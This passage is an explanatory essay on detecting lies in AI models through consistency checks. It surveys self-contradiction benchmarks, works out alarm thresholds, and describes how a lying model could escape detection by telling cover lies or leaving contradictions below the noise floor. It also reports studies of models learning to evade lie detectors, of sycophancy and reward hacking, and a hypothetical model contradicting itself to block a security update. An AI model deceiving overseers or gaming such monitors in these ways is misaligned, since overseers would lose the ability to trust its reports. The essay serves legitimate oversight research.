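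The language models of the time did much worse. GPT-4's forecasts for an event and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases, and its forecasts for paraphrases of the same question differed by more than 20 points in 12.5%. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, it had large violations in 58.8% of cases. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Large negation violations fell to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%, a trade-off like the one Paleka and colleagues later found.

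The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it denied bail but granted it when the same defendant's criminal record was made worse.

### Five versions of one question

A more recent paper, *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026), uses 350 families of simple logic puzzles, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question says that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The first reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive ("if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining"). The second asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, the third asks whether the ground is not wet, and the fourth puts the question in the passive voice.

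A family passes only if all five answers are correct. This is stricter than requiring consistency, because a model that makes the same mistake in every version fails without contradicting itself.

GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but only 86.6% of its families passed. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did just as well on the base questions, but only 60.3% of its families passed. GPT-5.4 did worst on families with nested negation, half of which failed. One such question was whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals.

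Telling the models to think step by step made no significant difference. Turning up GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning setting didn't affect the total, but it raised the pass rate for nested negation from 50% to 94% and lowered the rate for questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. The drop was mostly because the model kept answering "cannot be determined", which Gu and Chen attribute to excessive caution. If some of those questions require inferring "some" from "all", that answer would be defensible for them, because in modern logic "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that any unicorns exist.

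### From families to single checks

An overseer needs to know how often a single check fails. Suppose the overseer checks each of the four reformulations against the base question, every check fails with the same probability *v*, the failures are independent, and a family passes whenever all four checks do. The share of families that pass is then (1 − *v*)^4. For GPT-5.4,

*v* = 1 − 0.866^(1/4) ≈ 3.5%.

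The rate is higher if the failures cluster in a few families, and would reach 13.4% if every failing family failed all four checks. Gu and Chen's results for each kind of reformulation allow a more direct count of failures, out of 1,400 comparisons per model.

| Model | Families that passed | Failures per check, estimated from families | Failures per check, counted by reformulation |
|---|---|---|---|
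| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3% | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 85.4% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 86.6% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.9% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The two estimates are close for the GPT-5.4 models without extra reasoning. For the others, the estimate from families is too low, probably because their failures cluster. An honest model that fails 4% of checks would fail at least one of ten independent checks about a third of the time.

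Failure rates also varied widely between checks. GPT-5.4-mini failed 27.6% of the checks that turned a rule around but only 1.3% of those that used the passive voice. An overseer would therefore need a separate noise floor for each kind of relation. These figures come from short puzzles that models answered in April 2026, so they are only a rough guide to newer models or to questions about a real software package.

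### When larger models do worse

Larger models aren't always more consistent. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (September 2026), Richardson, Anderson and colleagues tested 12 models straight from pretraining, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Rather than asking questions, they measured the probability each model gave a certain next word and adjusted it for the number of other plausible words. A model that accepts "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" should also accept "mammal".

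The score was the share of cases where a model satisfied the rule better than a baseline that gave every statement a 50% chance. On implications like this one, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 79.7% and the largest 45.2%. On transitivity, which adds the premise that every dog is a mammal, the scores were 81.0% and 40.4%. Scores also fell with size among Llama and Qwen models. On negation, every model scored between about 16% and 23%, whatever its size.

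Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that the larger models reason worse. The larger Gemma models more often gave the specific word a higher probability than the general one, perhaps because people are more likely to call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal. A model can also pass by giving "dog" a low probability, because an implication holds whenever its first part is false. These results show that size alone doesn't guarantee consistency, but they are weak evidence of how often a finished assistant would contradict itself.

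In the July 2026 paper *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom gave 29 finished models 14,320 questions on words such as "probably", "might" and "must". They turned written reasoning off or kept it low where possible. For example, if Savir must be at the party, is it true that he will probably be there? Many questions also came in a negated form, such as "Is it false that...?"

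Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where the right answer was yes and questions where it was no, then took the lower figure as its score. A model that always answers yes scores 0, and one that answers at random scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.68, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.57.

The answer key may explain some of these low scores. If Savir might be at the party, it doesn't follow that he probably will be, so the right answer to "Is it true that he probably will be?" is no. The key then requires a yes to "Is it false that he probably will be?", even though he may be likely to come. A careful model could reasonably say no to both. Counting only the questions without negation raises Opus 4.7's score to 0.87 and Gemma's to 0.98. But even then only ten models do better than guessing, so the weaker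 ones do tend to answer yes or no regardless of the logic.

### Random sampling and wording

Honest contradictions have several sources, and the remedies differ. The table gives a rough summary.

| Source | Does averaging reduce it? | Do more capable models reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, unless the model is evenly split | Unclear |
| Wording | Only if the overseer varies the wording | Yes, on some tests |
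| Mishandled negation | Probably not | Partly |
| Real uncertainty | No | Only where they know more |
| Errors in the test questions | No | No |
| Inconsistent beliefs | No | Partly |

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often models acting as judges changed their verdict on the same question. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found that results varied between runs at a temperature of 0.

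Tiny differences in how computer chips do arithmetic may cause some of this remaining variation. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these differences significantly affect words the model gives a probability of about 20% to 80%, and have almost no effect on words with a probability near 0% or 100%.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer removes most random contradictions. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will match that answer about 99% of the time. But this doesn't work if the model is evenly split between two answers. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts flipped half the time even at a temperature of zero.

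Randomness usually explains only a small part of the noise floor. It accounted for less than a fifth of the large paraphrase violations that Fluri and colleagues found. *Beyond Calibration* reports a similar result for Jev, a model built to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers asked it every question twice, and its violations on claims and their negations were about five times as large as random variation would produce.

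Changes in wording matter more. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reworded the rules in deduction problems without changing their meaning, for instance by turning "if A, then B" into "either not A, or B". The three models they tested changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than when the researchers repeated the original wording. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt hardly helped.

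Difficulty probably wasn't the main reason the answers changed when problems were rewritten. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of rewritten versions that were similarly complicated, and for one pair the answers still differed in 19.2% of cases. When the wording stayed the same, Qwen3-Next-80B changed its answer only 2.6% of the time. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of the problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%. If difficulty were the main cause, most of the changes should have been in one direction.

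Averaging over several wordings can remove this kind of error, but repeating the same wording can't. Newer models may also be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence on a related topic before each question and measured how much the answers changed. Across 26 models, newer ones tended to give more stable answers to high-school statistics questions. On all six benchmarks, answers that changed more were more likely to be wrong.

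### Negation and faulty questions

Even some recent models contradict themselves when a question is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the ordinary version correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time.

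In the open models Yoon and colleagues examined, this happened more often when the model was more confident of the original answer. They traced it to how the models process "not". The word mainly weakens the original answer and strengthens some alternative, such as Paris, so an answer with enough support can remain the model's top choice. Averaging probably wouldn't help, because the model makes this mistake most reliably on the facts it is most confident about.

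How often a model contradicts itself also depends on how the overseer reads its answers. *Beyond Calibration* asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. Going by the probability of the first word of its reply, the model answered no to both questions in 196 of 480 cases. When asked to write out a probability instead, it put both answers on the same side of 50% in only 57 cases. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation almost always added up to 1, so not every model has this problem.

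Some apparent mistakes with negation come from ambiguous English. In a test by Hasan and colleagues, Opus 4.7 got 78% of questions right when they used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 21% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". But people often ask "Is it not correct that...?" when they expect agreement, and a yes then means the statement is correct. An overseer can avoid this ambiguity by asking "Is the following statement false?"

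Other tests have debatable answer keys. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026), 16 open models followed simple chains of deduction, and many of the models did so almost perfectly up to 128 steps. When the researchers added a premise that contradicted a step in the chain, ordinary chat models almost never gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate". But the prompt didn't include an instruction to give that answer when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every conclusion.

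Improving a model doesn't fix errors in the test questions. If 1% of a test's checks have the wrong answer key, a perfect model will still fail those checks. As models improve, these errors will make up a growing share of the remaining violations, so an overseer who wants a very low noise floor has to examine the questions as carefully as the answers.

### Uncertainty and inconsistent beliefs

A model can contradict itself even if its beliefs are coherent. Suppose it is 60% sure that a valve has failed and 60% sure that a sensor has failed. If it has to answer yes or no, its best answer to each question is yes. But if the failures are independent, the chance that both have happened is 36%, so its best answer to "Have both failed?" is no. The three answers break the rule for "and", although each was the model's honest best guess. Asking again would produce the same answers. The overseer can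 avoid this problem by asking for probabilities instead.

Jev's violations were concentrated on questions where it was unsure. But when the researchers read the probability of Qwen3.8-27B's first word, that model was no more consistent on questions where it was confident than on those where it was unsure.

Some inconsistencies remain after averaging because they are part of what the model believes. Potash separated these from the effects of wording by asking for the same probabilities in three different ways. For probabilities near 50%, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both gave direct estimates that differed by about six percentage points from the estimates calculated from their other answers. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging would remove much of them, but Gemini's mostly stayed the same.

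Four of the seven models had persistent inconsistencies that Potash could distinguish from noise. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of them. Its inconsistencies were small, but they varied from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove them. Longer reasoning didn't help either. DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 40 times as much reasoning per answer as GPT-6.1 Sol but was less consistent.

Still, the beliefs of the most capable models seem fairly coherent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about 500 cases in each of three settings, one of which was judging whether a patient had kidney disease. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number from some of the answers, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the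 most capable models, this number put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Those models were also much less likely to give incompatible answers when the framing changed.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can change as it reasons. So if an overseer questions two copies separately and each reasons at length, they may sincerely reach different conclusions.

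## Telling a lie from an honest contradiction

Since honest models contradict themselves too, an overseer can count the failed consistency checks around one answer and raise an alarm when there are more than an honest model would likely produce.

Suppose the overseer asks whether a function sends user data and compares the answer with 20 related ones, each of which should be either the same or the opposite. An honest model breaks each relation 10% of the time, which is within the range that recent tests found. Assume for now that the violations are independent. An honest answer then leaves two violations on average. If *X* is the number of violations and the alarm goes off at seven, the chance that an honest answer triggers it is

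Pr[*X* ≥ 7] = Σ C(20, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(20 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 20,

where C(20, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checks out of 20. This comes to about 0.24%.

An isolated lie reverses the result of every check. Most of these checks would have passed without the lie, so it causes 18 violations on average and fails to trigger the alarm less than once in a billion times.

### False alarms when lies are rare

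If one answer in a million is a lie, the overseer would have to deal with about 2,400 false alarms for every lie found.

Lie detector tests on people have the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators. A test more accurate than any real polygraph, set to catch 16 of the 20, would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The same test works far better on criminal suspects. When half the people tested are lying, it wrongly flags about one person for every five liars it catches, according to the report's appendix, *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*.

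An overseer can likewise make a larger share of alarms correct by testing only questions that a model has some reason to lie about. If one answer in 100 were a lie, about 81% of the alarms in the worked case would be caused by lies.

Raising the alarm threshold also helps. Nearly all the false alarms come from answers with only seven or eight violations. An alarm at 14 violations would still catch 99.8% of isolated lies, and only about two honest answers in ten billion would trigger it. The main reason to keep a lower threshold is that a liar may repair some of the contradictions.

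### Leaving some contradictions unrepaired

Because of the noise, a liar doesn't need a complete cover set. Suppose the model tells enough cover lies to repair 16 of the 20 relations. The four relations still broken produce 3.6 violations on average and the other 16 produce 1.6, for a total of 5.2. The chance of reaching the alarm threshold of seven falls from almost 100% to 16%.

| Relations the lie still breaks | Average violations | Chance of an alarm | False alarms for each lie found |
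|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | Almost 100% | 2,400 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 93% | 2,600 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 57% | 4,200 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 16% | 15,000 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.4% | 99,000 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.24% | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the lie is no more likely than an honest answer to trigger the alarm. Lowering the threshold to five would catch 69% of the lies that still break four relations, but about 43,000 honest answers in a million would also trigger the alarm.

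More checks can separate the two cases again. If the overseer makes 100 independent checks and the liar still breaks a fifth of the relations, an alarm at 20 violations catches 99% of these lies, and only 0.2% of honest answers trigger it. But the liar may be able to repair the new relations too. If the lie breaks only four of the 100 relations, the same alarm catches it about 2% of the time, because the extra checks add only noise. More checks therefore help only if they raise the minimum cut, the smallest number of relations the liar has to break.

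### When honest violations come together

Honest violations are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 20 checks fall into four groups of five, and each group depends on one fact, such as whether a firewall is running. If the model is confused about the firewall, all five checks in that group fail. Each check still fails 10% of the time, but confusion about two of the four facts is now enough to trigger the alarm. The chance of this is 5.2%, so false alarms per million honest answers rise from about 2,400 to 52,000.

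To get back to 0.24%, the overseer would need 20 groups, or 100 checks, with an alarm at 35 violations. To catch lies that break a fifth of the relations, as 100 independent checks would, it would need 500 checks. Adding more checks to the same four groups wouldn't help.

All 20 checks also depend on the same answer to the main question. Suppose an honest model gets that answer wrong 1% of the time, perhaps because it overlooks a "not", but answers the related questions normally. Each mistake would violate about 18 checks, just as an isolated lie would. In a million answers, these mistakes would cause 10,000 false alarms, and neither adding checks nor using a threshold of 14 would remove them.

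Asking the main question again helps if the mistake was random. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for each stock forecast five times, it gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, and averaging the answers made the forecasts only slightly more coherent. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the overseer can't tell it from a lie by counting violations. The alarm is still useful, since the overseer shouldn't rely on the answer either way.

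### What lowering the noise achieves

If an honest model broke each relation 1% of the time, the overseer could set the alarm at four violations. The alarm would then go off for about 43 in a million honest answers and catch 97% of the lies that still break four relations. A liar who repaired one more relation, leaving three broken, would escape about 85% of the time. With 10% noise and an alarm at seven, a liar could leave four broken and escape about as often. Less noise therefore forces a liar to tell more cover lies, which matters if training limits how many it can tell, but it doesn't expose a liar who has repaired every broken relation.

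Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as that the user had just had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%, made forecasts less coherent. This noise is easy to avoid. Forecasts also became less coherent when the events had richer logical connections, which may be harder to avoid because an overseer needs those connections to catch a lie.

Ordinary training may even create contradictions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a proof that can be illustrated with two groups of writers. One group asserts a claim, the other denies it, and each produces half the training text. If the first group wrote 60% of the formal texts but only 40% of the informal ones, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% when asked formally and 40% when asked informally. More text of the same kind wouldn't close the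 gap, so training would have to compare the two answers to remove it.

### Training models to be consistent

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making such comparisons a general part of training. Developers would keep the usual rewards for good answers and add a penalty whenever a group of related answers breaks a rule. Pres and colleagues warn that a penalty alone could produce models that avoid contradictions by saying very little.

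*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases of a question, without using any correct answers. A language model judged 59% of the trained model's answers accurate, compared with 52% for a model rewarded for matching the wording of correct answers. Yoon and colleagues found that models often ignore "not". They reduced these errors by training models to change their preferred answer more strongly when they had been confident of the original one.

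Dragonevskiy's experiments show how consistency training can go wrong. He trained a small model on questions with known answers and added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee from its contradictions. Before training, the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation typically added up to a total about 47 percentage points away from 100%. Afterwards, the gap was less than one point. But in two of the four runs, the model had become consistent but less accurate. It sometimes answered 50% to everything, and sometimes gave confident answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

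Dragonevskiy then also scored the model against the truth on some of the claims used in the bets. Eight of ten new runs avoided collapse, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% for models trained without the betting penalty. When he tried the method on a larger model, one of four runs still collapsed. The known answers helped keep the model's consistent answers close to the truth, as anchor questions do in checking.

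The penalty also has to measure the right thing. *CLARity* (2025) reports a test in which a simple program rewarded reasoning that matched certain text patterns. The model learned to write short responses that fitted the patterns, and its accuracy fell by 11.4%.

### Honesty or better cover lies

None of these experiments involved a model with a reason to lie. A penalty on contradictions makes an isolated lie less attractive to such a model, but the model can avoid the penalty in two ways. Suppose it gains 10 points for the lie about the software function and loses one for each violation. An isolated lie leaves 16 more violations than an honest answer, so the model loses six points overall. One way to avoid this is to falsify all 20 related answers, which removes the extra violations. If a judge recognises 5% of those false answers and deducts five points for each, the model loses five points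 on average and still gains five overall.

Doubling the penalty for violations would greatly lower the isolated lie's score but leave the covered lie's score unchanged. If the judge recognised 15% of the cover lies, however, they would lower the score by 15 points and honesty would score highest. The penalty therefore favours honesty only when cover lies lower the score enough in some other way.

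Training might still lead a model to honesty if the model learns cover lies one at a time. Training changes a model gradually, and if nearly all its related answers are true, correcting the lie removes about 16 violations at once. A single cover lie removes at most one, and it may break other relations, as it did on the random graph. But the model could instead learn a general habit, such as answering every question as if the function were harmless, which would change all the related answers together.

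*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can remove the same kind of inconsistency by changing either what a model says about itself or what it does. The researchers compared a model's description of which requests it refuses with its actual behaviour. When they trained the descriptions, another model's success at using them to predict refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour instead, the model's failure rate on a test with harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%. The researchers could choose which to change, but an overseer who penalises a contradiction between a lie and a true answer can't choose which answer to change without knowing which one is the lie.

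The best evidence of the danger comes from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026). Africa and Mani applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Consistency training usually reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased *sycophancy*, here the habit of agreeing with users who gave wrong answers to maths problems. In the main tests, only 25% of the runs reduced sycophancy.

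One consistency training method records a model's answer to a plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the question contains a misleading cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that this kind of training makes models more robust to such cues. Africa and Mani explain that earlier work started with models whose plain answers were usually sound. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the training often copied the bad answer. The effect was strongest in models straight from pretraining and almost disappeared in models that developers had already trained as assistants.

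Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies between situations and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. They didn't test models that scheme against their developers, but they expect scheming to be coherent. If they are right, consistency training would remove careless lies but might strengthen a lie that the model keeps consistent.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied the incentive more directly, with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. They gave a truthful answer one point, an undetected lie two points and a detected lie minus one. If the detector catches a share *p* of lies, a typical lie earns

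2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*,

which is less than one point whenever *p* is above a third. Yet a model that could try out many answers during training lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. It had learned to tell the lies that the detector missed. When the detector caught 95%, the model lied only 8% of the time. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers, and so couldn't experiment, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

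The same could happen with consistency checks. The table's 16% is the chance of catching a lie that still breaks four relations, but a model trained against the alarm could learn which lies break fewer.

### What to do after an alarm

An overseer can investigate the answer, decline to act on it, or use the alarm as a penalty in training.

The overseer can start investigating by running another 20 checks on different facts. If honest violations in the two rounds are independent, the 2,400 false alarms fall to about six, and an isolated lie will almost certainly trigger both alarms. But a lie that still breaks four relations in each round would trigger both only 2.5% of the time. The second round also wouldn't clear an honest model that had made a mistake on the main question, so the overseer eventually needs evidence from outside the model.

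Research on interviews with people supports this. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants and finds that liars were as consistent from one statement to the next as people telling the truth. Liars try to repeat their story, while truthful people search their memory again and remember slightly different things, according to *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) made repetition harder by holding a second interview a week later without warning and asking for quick answers. Consistency alone then distinguished truth from lies about 70% of the time. In the combined studies, liars and truthful people differed much more in how well their statements matched outside evidence, especially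 when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually.

For an AI model, the outside evidence might be the code or a log of network traffic. The overseer could also use a detector that reads the model's internal activity, but its result may be hard to interpret. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight such detectors on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed to identify the falsehoods reliably.

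Declining to act is the safest response when an answer matters and waiting does little harm. The company in the software example could choose not to install the package. At a false alarm rate of 0.24%, it would rarely reject an honest answer, but at 5.2% it would reject about one in 19. A model could also exploit this rule by contradicting itself to keep the company from installing a security update.

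A training penalty is the riskiest response. If only one answer in a million is a lie, nearly all the penalties fall on honest answers, and the few that fall on lies may teach the model to hide them better. The overseer can reduce this risk by investigating first and then training the model on the answer the evidence supports. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an alarm sent the answer to a more careful and expensive reviewer, but lies that didn't trigger the alarm could still be rewarded.

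Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring out of training to check whether the model has adapted. For instance, an overseer could train on negations and paraphrases and save other relations for detecting lies. But training may make even those other relations less informative. Dragonevskiy trained models only on contradictions between pairs of answers, but the models also became more consistent on rules linking three answers, such as "if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C." That is an improvement in an honest model, but a lying model might learn to keep its lies consistent across relations the overseer never used in training.
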